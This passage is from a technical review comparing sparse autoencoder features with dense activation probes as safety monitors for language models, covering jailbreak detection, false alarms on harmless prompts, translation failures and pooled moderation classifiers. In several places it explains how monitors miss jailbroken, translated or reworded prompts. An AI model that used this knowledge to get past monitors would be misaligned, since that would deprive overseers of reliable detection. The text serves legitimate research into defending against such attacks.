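The dictionary may also lack some of the necessary directions, so a probe would have to approximate them with other features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an SAE can miss most directions and still reconstruct activations fairly well. In a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most active ones. TopK SAEs recovered 43% in the same test, so the result depends heavily on the type of SAE.

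The last explanation is that accidental patterns in the training data may have features as clear as those for danger or violence, so a k-sparse probe could just as easily select those. In an early version of the data, one of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions and HarmBench contained only instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. This also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcut, so the SAE contributed to the dense probe's score. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the patterns without the SAE, given more time.

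Better SAEs could fix unclear or missing features but would not make harmful intent itself simpler. Either missing directions or accidental patterns could explain the near-perfect scores in distribution and the weaker ones outside it, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

A reader who commented on the post alongside Marks argued that the comparison was unfair because SAE features contain less information than the activation and are almost linear, so a probe on them can learn only part of what a linear probe on the activation can. This is correct for one feature on one token, but not quite true for several features, because each has its own cut-off at zero. A probe on two features that point in opposite directions can flag both extremes and ignore the middle, which no linear probe can do. The reader also overlooked that the team restricted the probe to improve generalisation.

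The same reader also suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, and that the SAE may have found the model's version. The feature would then get some prompts wrong by the benchmark's standard while describing the model correctly. A fairer test of the SAE would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. The SAE could therefore still be a good description of the model, but that would not help a developer who needs to catch what people consider harmful. A member of the DeepMind team similarly replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't.

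### SAEGuardBench

Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), extended the comparison to four models with a benchmark called SAEGuardBench. It covers eight detection methods and six datasets. On every model, probes on SAE features did worse than linear probes on the original activations:

| Model | AUROC, original activations | AUROC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
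| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

According to Rahman, the gap persisted across layers, with wider SAEs and with nonlinear classifiers. This suggests the problem is not limited to single-feature monitors. Three of the gaps are also far larger than the out-of-distribution loss that Smith and colleagues measured on SAE copies.

Rahman blames the low variance of the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, which means the SAE's training does little to preserve them. The paper supports this with a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, within a safety-related subspace. The second component accounts for 13% of the variance in the SAE's copy but 58% of the variance in what the SAE leaves out. This fits the explanation, but the percentages are shares of different totals, so they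 don't show directly how much of the component is lost. If the SAE reproduces 80% of the subspace's variance, then out of 100 units, the copy contains $0.13 \times 80 = 10.4$ units of this component and the error contains $0.58 \times 20 = 11.6$, so about half of it survives. If the SAE reproduces 90%, about two-thirds survives. A linear probe on the SAE's copy, as in the DeepMind experiment, would measure the loss more directly.

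Another of Rahman's results suggests a different cause. Classifiers given both the original activations and the SAE features recovered between 88% and 106% of the performance of probes on the original activations alone. Such a classifier could match the original probe by giving every SAE feature a weight of zero, so where it recovered only 88%, the extra inputs must have made it harder to fit, presumably because there were too many of them for the number of labelled prompts. The same difficulty could explain part of the gap for classifiers that used SAE features alone. Values above 100% may be due to chance, or the features may have made some of the information easier to use, although they can't add any that the activations lack.

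In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found the opposite on safety-critical classification tasks. Their SAE features outperformed both the original activations and word counts, with a class-averaged F1 above 0.8. Whether SAE features perform better may depend on the tasks and the method of combining tokens.

### A score below chance

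The AUROC of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is slightly below chance, and what it means depends on the size of the test set. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, random guessing would score 0.477 or lower about one time in five, so the features may have given the classifier no useful information. With 2,000 of each, random guessing would score that low less than one time in a hundred, so the classifier would probably have learned a pattern that reversed in the test data.

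The SAE alone probably doesn't explain either outcome. In a public SAE for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, Assogba and colleagues found features whose strength changed consistently when they put a harmful request inside a jailbreak, so features on this model can reflect jailbreaks. Extreme activation values also seem unlikely to explain the outcomes. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed, the accuracy of probes on 20 features changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B. However, they used ordinary tasks, such as judging sentiment and sorting news.

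The choice of tokens could matter more. Chat models use special tokens to mark where messages begin and end, and Assogba and colleagues left these alone because they are generally unlike the SAEs' training data. A benchmark that read SAE features at such a token might get meaningless values, while a probe on the original activation could still work. This is a guess, because Rahman does not specify on the project page which SAEs the benchmark uses, which tokens it reads or how it combines them.

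A mismatch between training and test prompts could even push the score below 0.5. Assogba and colleagues measured each feature's strength on the words of a harmful request, both alone and inside a jailbreak. All of the top 25 features for Llama-3.1-8B were weaker inside the jailbreak, and only six of them fired on those words in any jailbroken training prompt. A monitor trained on plain requests to rely on such features would give jailbroken requests low scores, perhaps lower than harmless prompts would get.

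The researchers picked these 25 features for their large and consistent changes, so they are not typical. They also may not represent harm. Their automatic descriptions include music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes, and many have nearly the same average strength on plain requests. They may instead respond to something that plain prompts share, such as the request coming near the start. Still, they show how a monitor that looks reliable on direct requests could miss the same words in a jailbreak.

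The 0.477 figure is therefore weak evidence of how much jailbreak information SAEs lose. The gaps of more than 0.2 on the two Gemma models are better evidence that SAE features made worse monitors in Rahman's tests, though the same doubts about the set-up apply to the exact size of those gaps.

Rahman's practical proposal, InterpGuard, flags prompts with a linear probe on the original activations rather than with the SAE. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. For flagged prompts only, the system then lists the strongest SAE features and their labels. In 98% of harmful prompts, the top ten included a safety-related concept, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the same is true of harmless prompts. The listed features are also not necessarily what triggered the probe. If the probe flagged a prompt because of its formatting, the system could still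 display a convincing list of dangerous topics.

### Dense probes and harmless prompts that sound harmful

Dense probes have scored well below an AUROC of 0.999 on other tests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests with similarly worded unsafe ones, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On kinds of XSTest prompt left out of their training data, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878–0.931 across four models. The best classifier using only the text reached 0.728, so the probes were detecting more than keywords.

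Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound toxic. The probes' AUROC fell to 0.669–0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59–81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29–42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The overall false-alarm rate would therefore depend on how often users' harmless prompts sound toxic. If 1% did, and a probe flagged 35% of those and no others, it would flag 0.35% of harmless prompts. At a company whose staff mostly ask about malware, the rate could approach 35%.

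Changing the threshold would not solve this. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts generally scored lower.

Smith and colleagues also tested their probe on harmless prompts that sound toxic, so the contrast with their AUROC of 0.999 needs explaining. Averaging over many easy prompts, which can hide failures on hard ones, cannot be the main reason. Even if the probe ranked every other pair correctly, an AUROC of 0.84 on alarming prompts would allow 0.999 overall only if those prompts made up less than 1% of the harmless ones. The use of chat models doesn't explain the difference either, since Tsatsos's probes reached only about 0.69–0.85 on OR-Bench when applied to the chat versions.

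Differences in the data are a more likely reason. Smith and colleagues had nine times as many training examples, with harmful text in both classes. Their harmful and harmless test prompts also seem to have come largely from different collections, so small differences in style could have helped the probe, despite the clean-up and the harmless tasks built around alarming text. OR-Bench, by contrast, provides both harmful and harmless prompts, all on sensitive topics.

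Differences between prompt collections can mislead dense probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of malicious prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same sets correctly, but only 0–31% of malicious prompts from HarmBench, apparently because they had learned the phrasing. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the probes recognised only 8–37% of the new prompts as harmless. After the researchers reworded these prompts, the probes recognised 83–100% as harmless. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest as harmful.

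Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Their experiments support this for probes trained on data like theirs, but not for every dense probe. Tsatsos's probes, which were trained on prompts with alarming words in both classes, clearly beat text classifiers on XSTest. Some failures on HarmBench could also come from a badly placed threshold.

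A dense probe may also detect the model's intention to refuse, which is of little use against a jailbreak that removes that intention. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 activation monitors on 15 chat models, with harmful and harmless requests in new wording, persuasive framing and jailbreaks. They set the thresholds so that a monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Reading activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals. If a monitor flagged everything the model refused, this would amount to catching only about 18% of the harmful prompts that the model answered:

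$$\frac{0.44 - 0.32}{1 - 0.32} \approx 0.18$$

Some of the responses counted as answers were refusals worded in ways that the automatic check did not recognise. Monitors that read the end of the user's request depended much less on whether the model would refuse, but they caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused. Linear and small neural-network probes at that position only matched classifiers that read the text. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest judging monitors on their independence from the model's behaviour as well as on accuracy.

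None of these three studies tested single SAE features on the same prompts, so the dense probes' false alarms are not evidence that single-feature alarms work better. A feature for dangerous topics would probably respond to many of the same harmless prompts. The dense probe's advantage in the DeepMind experiment is still valid because the methods were compared on the same data, but 0.999 is not a realistic estimate of how well the probe would perform in use.

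### Using features to resist jailbreaks

SAE features have been more successful at changing what a model does. Assogba and colleagues used the features that jailbreaks weaken or strengthen to make models more resistant. For each feature they computed $\Delta$, its average strength on plain harmful requests minus its average on the same words inside jailbreaks. They then shifted the selected features by this amount, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, and added the reconstruction error back:

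$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,(z + \alpha\, m \odot \Delta) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $m$ is 1 for selected features and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Since $\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, almost everything cancels:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

The method therefore adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt. It doesn't have to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and it shifts activations along the selected features' directions even when those features are inactive. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct also remains available to the model. A monitor on SAE features has neither advantage, because it needs the right features to fire on each harmful prompt and stay inactive on harmless ones.

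Assogba and colleagues scored safety out of 100 and allowed no measure of usefulness to fall by more than 10 points. Under that limit, their sparse method raised the safety score from 53.3 to 70.4 on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 67.5 to 74.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. The dense method, which steered with the average difference between the original activations, reached 57.3 and 67.4. The two methods were almost equal on Gemma-2-9B. On types of jailbreak absent from training, the sparse method was better on all four models. The DeepMind team had hoped to find this kind of advantage in detection. However, the dense method here was a simple difference of averages, not a trained probe.

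The vector affects every prompt, so it also worsens responses to harmless requests that nobody flagged. On Gemma-2-2B, under the same 10-point limit, the safety score rose from 53.9 to 63.3 while the instruction-following score fell from 65.7 to 56.4. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* had earlier found that strengthening refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even on safe prompts unrelated to refusal.

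## 113 classification tasks with linear and nonlinear baselines

Harmful intent may be an unusually difficult concept for SAEs, so the jailbreak results don't establish how well SAE features work as classifiers in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compares them with other methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some tasks are as simple as spotting the phrase "living room". Others involve judging whether a headline ran on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. A few are closer to safety monitoring, such as recognising spam, hate speech and toxic messages to chatbots.

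Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the team repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe read a single layer at the last token of the text and trained on up to 1,024 examples.

### Choosing features and choosing methods

To build a k-sparse probe, the researchers ranked the SAE's features by how much their average strength differed between the two classes. If $T_1$ is the set of training texts with the answer "yes", $T_0$ the set with the answer "no", and $z_{ij}$ the strength of feature $j$ on text $i$, the difference is

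$$D_j = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i\in T_1} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i\in T_0} z_{ij}\right|$$

They kept the $k$ features with the largest $D_j$ and fitted a logistic regression to them. This ranking favours features with large strengths, even if they separate the classes poorly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that adjusting for each feature's typical strength works better when $k$ is below 32. Results for very small groups of features may therefore be slightly pessimistic.

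The SAE probes competed with five baselines on the original activations:

- logistic regression, which is the dense linear probe
- logistic regression on the activations' main principal components
- k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a neural network with one to three small hidden layers

The last three baselines are nonlinear, but logistic regression had the highest test score more often than any other. A dense probe therefore seldom needed interactions between directions on these tasks.

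Trying many methods and reporting the best test score overstates how well the chosen method works. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by picking the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and scoring only that method on the test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The change in test score measures what SAE probes would add for someone who already has the other methods.

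### More features, better probes

Accuracy rose on almost every task as $k$, the number of features, increased from 1 to 512. Most tasks improved smoothly, as one would expect if weak evidence is spread over many features. A few improved suddenly at some value of $k$, perhaps because an important feature ranked low. The size of the dictionary hardly mattered, but SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes.

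The main comparison used probes on 16 and 128 features. The selection rule chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding a method can lower the score because, with limited validation data, a slightly worse method can win by luck. The researchers held back a fifth of the training examples for validation, and an AUROC of 0.9 measured on about 205 examples has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The selection rule doesn't explain the whole result, though, since SAE probes also did worse on average in direct comparisons.

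The size of the gap varies between tasks. These are AUROCs for probes at the last token:

| Task | Dense linear probe | 128 SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spam | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Moral judgements | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.891 | 0.823 |

When the dense probe is almost perfect, the SAE probe is too. On harder tasks, the SAE probe usually does worse than the dense probe, even with 128 features.

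### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

If sparse probes need fewer labels than dense ones, their advantage should appear when training data are scarce. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no average benefit from SAE probes at any size. With very few examples, the selection rule mostly chose SAE probes, but only because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

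They also varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The rule chose SAE probes more often at the extremes, but average performance again did not improve. In a third experiment they flipped up to half of the labels at random. This corrupted the validation labels too, so they compared the dense linear probe directly with a probe on 128 features. The dense probe did better on average. SAE probes had no overall advantage on Llama 3.1 8B under any of these conditions either, although they did clearly better on a few tasks.

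A safety monitor may face a much greater imbalance than 5%, with perhaps three confirmed cases of misbehaviour and thousands of harmless examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this by training spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. Compared with training on equal numbers of each, using all the ordinary emails raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points, averaged over their five best probes. On a test of honesty, the same approach with 340 negative examples raised recall by 3 points. But when they tested the spam probes on text messages, recall was 3 points lower than with balanced training.

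Their SAE probes used 1,024 features, so the experiment didn't directly test single-feature alarms. But it suggests that a developer with few positive examples needn't rely on one feature. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and that deception may behave differently.

### The "living room" feature

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar inputs by making or borrowing altered test sets for eight tasks. They translated the text for three tasks, changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters for another three, and used harder versions of grammar and inference tests for the last two. SAE probes often lost more accuracy than the dense linear probe.

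One of the translated tasks was detecting the phrase "living room". A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

They had first suspected that the SAE probe was relying on accidental patterns. To check, they had a language model rank the probe's eight features by how relevant their labels were, then removed the least relevant ones. Going from eight features to one improved AUROC on the French text by only 0.024, far less than translation had lowered it. Of the eight, the feature that did best on the French text, with an AUROC of 0.648, had a label about scientific experiments. With 300 test examples, its lead over the living-room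 feature could easily be due to chance.

A lower threshold would not rescue an alarm built on the living-room feature. When a feature stays at zero on a positive case, that case gets the same score as all the negative cases on which it is also zero, so no threshold can separate them. Suppose, for simplicity, that a feature either fires at a fixed strength or not at all, and that it fires on a share $p$ of positive cases and $q$ of negative ones. Then

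$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.64 means that $p$ exceeds $q$ by 28 percentage points, so if the feature fires on 1% of negative cases, it catches 29% of positive ones. At the same 1% rate, a feature with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 99%. Someone who tested the alarm only in English would see the 99% figure and could not infer the 29% figure from the feature's label. If the SAE has a matching French feature, monitoring both would fix the problem, but the developer would have to know to look for it.

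The same thing could happen with a feature for dangerous chemicals or weapons, though not necessarily with every feature. A dense probe trained only on English can also fail in another language, but it has the advantage of giving every text a graded score, so a threshold chosen on a few French examples might recover some of the misses.

### When the right feature exists but the search misses it

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found a different reason for failures on new data. They looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, for instance from an accompanying passage. The best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on the kind of question used to choose them, compared with 0.9 for a dense linear probe.

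Both methods were erratic on other kinds of questions. Some features matched the dense probe on one new dataset but did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The dense probe did badly on questions about celebrities' ages, which the model can answer only if it has information about the person. The SAE contained good features for several of these datasets, but they were not the ones selected using the original training questions.

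Combining features improved accuracy on familiar questions but didn't beat the best single feature on unfamiliar ones. Adding more features chosen from the same narrow training data may not fix a single-feature monitor. The developer may need examples from more varied settings.

### A grammar feature that beat larger probes

One result favours a single feature. CoLA is a standard dataset of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE feature 369585 seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and it had an AUROC of 0.76 on the task. Some of its apparent false alarms were sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical.

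The researchers suspected that many of CoLA's labels were wrong, so they asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote. The vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. They then trained a dense linear probe, a probe on 128 features and a classifier on feature 369585 alone, all using the original labels. The three were about equally accurate when measured against the language models' votes on all sentences. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature was the most accurate, followed by the 128-feature probe, and the dense probe was much less accurate than either.

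A likely reason is that the dense probe had learned some of the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. A classifier on one feature can adjust little more than its threshold, so it is less able to learn those habits. This could matter for safety monitors because people often disagree about what counts as harmful or deceptive.

But the advantage is smaller than it sounds. A classifier that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would score zero on the disputed sentences, while a coin flip would score 50%. Since the three classifiers had similar accuracy overall, the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. If it led by 15 percentage points on the disputed quarter, for example, it would trail by about 5 points on the rest. The dense probe could also help find the labeling errors, since most of the sentences it most confidently called ungrammatical, against CoLA's labels,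 were in fact ungrammatical.

Other features worked for reasons unrelated to the task. One fired mainly on punctuation, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82 for telling AI-written text from human writing because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. A developer choosing features by score might have accepted it. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a developer choosing by label would have overlooked it.

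### Do better SAEs close the gap?

The same study compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs, using SAEs with 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes with 16 features, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels point out that the newer designs had improved reconstruction, but the improvement evidently did not carry over to classification.

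Designs from 2026 have made modest progress. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) introduces BeFOND, which computes feature strengths over several steps. At each step, active features suppress others with overlapping directions, so a feature is less likely to fire on evidence another already accounts for. With 524,000 features, BeFOND's best single features averaged 78.9% accuracy on the 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. The differences were smaller with five features.

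Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) state in *Shaped SAEs* that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the objections raised by the 113-task study. This seems premature, since they describe their gains on those tasks as marginal.

These scores may understate how much SAEs have improved. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known. Scores from k-sparse probes broadly tracked how well an SAE had recovered those features, but they levelled off before recovery was perfect, so they distinguished poorly between good SAEs. This matters less for a monitor, because its developer cares about the classification score.

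A reader who commented on Kantamneni and Engels's summary argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the baselines. One reason is that a concept may combine many basic features, a possibility Smith and colleagues raised for harmful intent. Another is that the model may not represent a task's concept directly at the layer tested. Someone replied that the choice of layer probably made little difference, but agreed that it could favour dense probes. If the reader is right, better SAE training might never produce the one feature that a single-feature monitor needs.

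### Removing massive activations

Delisle and Tan tested a more specific explanation for weak features, which is that massive activations put most of a model's variance along one direction. Massive activations are extremely large values that appear on certain tokens and help direct the model's attention to them. On such tokens in three of the models, ordinary SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active features to reproduce that direction, leaving about one for everything else.

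If this were an important cause of missed concepts, training SAEs with the dominant direction removed should produce better probes. Delisle and Tan compared the two kinds of SAE on four tasks, two about sentiment, one about news topics and one about emotions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the ordinary SAE first and the modified one second:

| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Dense linear probe |
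|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 / 58.2 | 78.8 / 79.7 | 82.6 / 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 / 60.0 | 78.9 / 79.3 | 82.0 / 82.9 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 / 58.8 | 79.4 / 79.3 | 83.3 / 82.9 | 86.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 / 60.8 | 79.8 / 80.1 | 83.9 / 83.9 | 86.4 |

Removing the direction made little difference. Across all eight models tested this way, single-feature accuracy rose in three and fell in five, never by more than 2.6 percentage points. Using 20 features instead of one in an ordinary SAE added 16 to 22 points. With 100 features, accuracy was still 1 to 4 points below the dense probe's.

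The single-feature results make one feature look like a worse monitor than it is, because the news and emotion tasks have more than two classes and one feature can't easily separate them all. The SAEs were also small, with only four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Neither problem affects the main comparison, since both kinds of SAE had the same number of features and were tested on the same tasks.

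### From ordinary text to harm

The 113 tasks make it unlikely that the weakness of SAE probes on jailbreaks is specific to harmful intent, but they don't show how large the gap will be for a particular kind of harm. An average over many tasks also poorly predicts how well any one monitor will work, because a monitor needs only one good feature. If an SAE represents some dangerous topic as cleanly as it represents "living room" in English, a single feature could work very well on familiar inputs.

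The tasks closest to safety still differ from monitoring. Hate speech and toxicity are mostly properties of the wording, while a polite request or a fictional story can conceal harmful intent. Nobody wrote the test texts to evade a monitor. Reading only the last token may also miss harm that appears earlier in a text. Pooling features over all tokens made SAE probes win more often, but a stronger pooled baseline removed much of that gain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that Gallifant and colleagues' favourable results on safety tasks need not contradict the 113-task study, because the two differ in how they combine tokens, choose features and set up baselines.

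The study also reports AUROC instead of recall at a low false-positive rate. Even its most unbalanced test sets contained 5% positive cases, which is probably a far larger share than in a monitor's ordinary use.

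## Pooling many features over a whole text: bioweapon and moderation classifiers

SAE features have done best as classifiers when researchers used hundreds or thousands of them together and read them across the whole text instead of at its last token. The usual method is max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. If $z_{t,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ on token $t$, the classifier computes

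$$m_j = \max_t z_{t,j}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, m_j + b$$

The maxima can come from different tokens, so the classifier can combine a dangerous topic in the first sentence with a request for instructions in the last. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that such classifiers could beat probes on the original activations. Researchers disagree about whether they would also beat the best available dense probes.

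### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

In a 2024 note, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They described the results as preliminary. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on other synthetic sets and one human-written set. The larger of their two models was Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they used an SAE with a million features. They included extra biology text in the SAE's training data.

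On the synthetic prompts, max-pooled features matched or slightly outperformed the original activations. The gap was larger on a test set that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. On that set, the features reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the activations. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be about 56% for the features and 30% for the activations.

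On the human-written prompts, by contrast, reading the last token worked better than max-pooling, and on Sonnet the original activations slightly outperformed the features. Adding biology text to the SAE's training data helped on every test set except this one. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may have overfitted to the synthetic prompts, because it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt.

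Both kinds of classifier also relied on academic formatting instructions, the false cue of harmlessness in the synthetic data. The feature for this cue was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Removing the feature and retraining the classifier lowered performance on those three sets but not on the human-written prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) similarly reports that SAE features for malicious prompts pick up dataset-specific shortcuts.

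The translated set was one of the three that contained the cue, so some of the features' advantage there may come from detecting a misleading style in Korean or Hebrew, which would not help a real monitor.

The three features in Bricken and colleagues' small decision tree responded to dangerous pathogens and to two ways of handling them. The thresholds were so close to zero that the tree mostly checked whether each feature had fired. Trees built on features did better than trees built on the original activations, but worse than a weighted sum of many features.

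### A classifier on what the SAE leaves out

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, which they call the residual. It did about as well as the classifiers trained on the features or on the full activation. This is puzzling, because if the features had captured the evidence of harm, little of it should remain in the residual.

They suggest an explanation that they did not test. The sparsity penalty makes an SAE report every strength as slightly too low. For a single feature with direction $d$ of length 1 and true strength $s$, training minimises

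$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which gives $z = s - \lambda/2$ when the feature fires. The residual then contains $(\lambda/2)\,d$, a faint copy of every active feature. A linear classifier can give a faint signal a large weight, so it may be able to work out from the residual which features fired.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. In a comparison on Sonnet where features did worse than the original activations, adding the residual classifier's prediction closed the gap. If that prediction had only repeated information already in the features, it should have added little. Rahman likewise recovered most of the lost performance on jailbreaks by adding the original activations to the features. Repeating Anthropic's test with a TopK SAE, which doesn't penalize feature strengths, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

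### OpenAI's moderation classifiers

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ran a broader test at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. They trained an SAE with 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations, without adding material on the topics they tested. The main dataset had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. The researchers also tested detecting wrong answers to factual questions and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

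Max-pooled SAE features generally did better than a dense linear probe at the last token, but they did worse on film reviews when training examples were scarce. This is probably because the model summarises a review's sentiment at its end, so the other tokens add mostly noise. Reading SAE features only at the last token improved the result. Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling barely helped them detect harmful intent, and they suspected a similar cause.

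About 1,000 features worked best regardless of the amount of training data, but the number of features made little difference overall. For harassment, ten features were competitive when the classifier had the full training set, so a concept can need several features without needing hundreds. Ten may be enough only with plenty of labels, because the researchers used the labels to choose those ten from 512,000. With few labels, the ranking is noisier, and a larger group is less likely to leave out an important feature.

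Tillman and Mossing also tried max-pooling each feature's scores from before the cut-off that sets most of them to zero, but it made no substantial difference. For these classifiers, weak scores just below the cut-off were not an important cause of missed cases. A feature has more chances to fire strongly over a whole passage than in an alarm that checks a single token.

They then trained classifiers only on English passages and tested them on other languages, or trained them on single messages and tested them on conversations. In two of four comparisons, the pooled SAE features transferred worse than the last-token dense probe, most clearly from English to other languages. They compared methods at equal performance on familiar data, so worse transfer doesn't necessarily mean a lower score on unfamiliar data. An SAE classifier that scores much higher than the probe on familiar data could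 lose more and still match it on unfamiliar data.

This result conflicts with Anthropic's result on translated prompts. OpenAI's SAE had no extra training on the topic, and Anthropic's test set contained the false cue, so OpenAI's result is probably the better guide to how an ordinary SAE performs. Gallifant and colleagues also found that toxicity classifiers trained on SAE features from English text did worse in other languages, with F1 15–20% lower than that of classifiers trained in those languages.

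### Why maxima suit sparse features

Max-pooling improved Tillman and Mossing's SAE classifiers but worsened their probes on the original activations. To see why, suppose an activation consists of just two numbers. Suppose also that a dangerous request adds (2, −2) to one token's activation and a mention of medicine adds (3, 3) to another's.

| | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the two tokens | (2, −2) and (3, 3) | (0, 0) and (3, 3) |
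| Maximum of each number | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Maximum of a "danger" feature and a "medicine" feature | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Maximum of the first number minus the second | 4 | 0 |

Taking the maximum of each number makes the two texts identical, so no classifier can separate them. The medicine token has the higher value for both numbers, so the maximum discards the dangerous token's values. An SAE with a feature for each concept avoids this because the medicine token leaves the danger feature at zero.

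The method in the table's last row avoids the problem without an SAE by computing a weighted difference on each token and then taking the maximum. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini on this principle. Their probes compute several learned scores for each token and take the highest value of each score across the text. The benefit of taking maxima therefore depends on having useful directions, which can come from an SAE or labelled examples.

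The effect of taking maxima over the original activations also varies. Bricken and colleagues found that maxima helped on their synthetic prompts even without an SAE. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, and some may happen to line up with a concept well enough to be useful.

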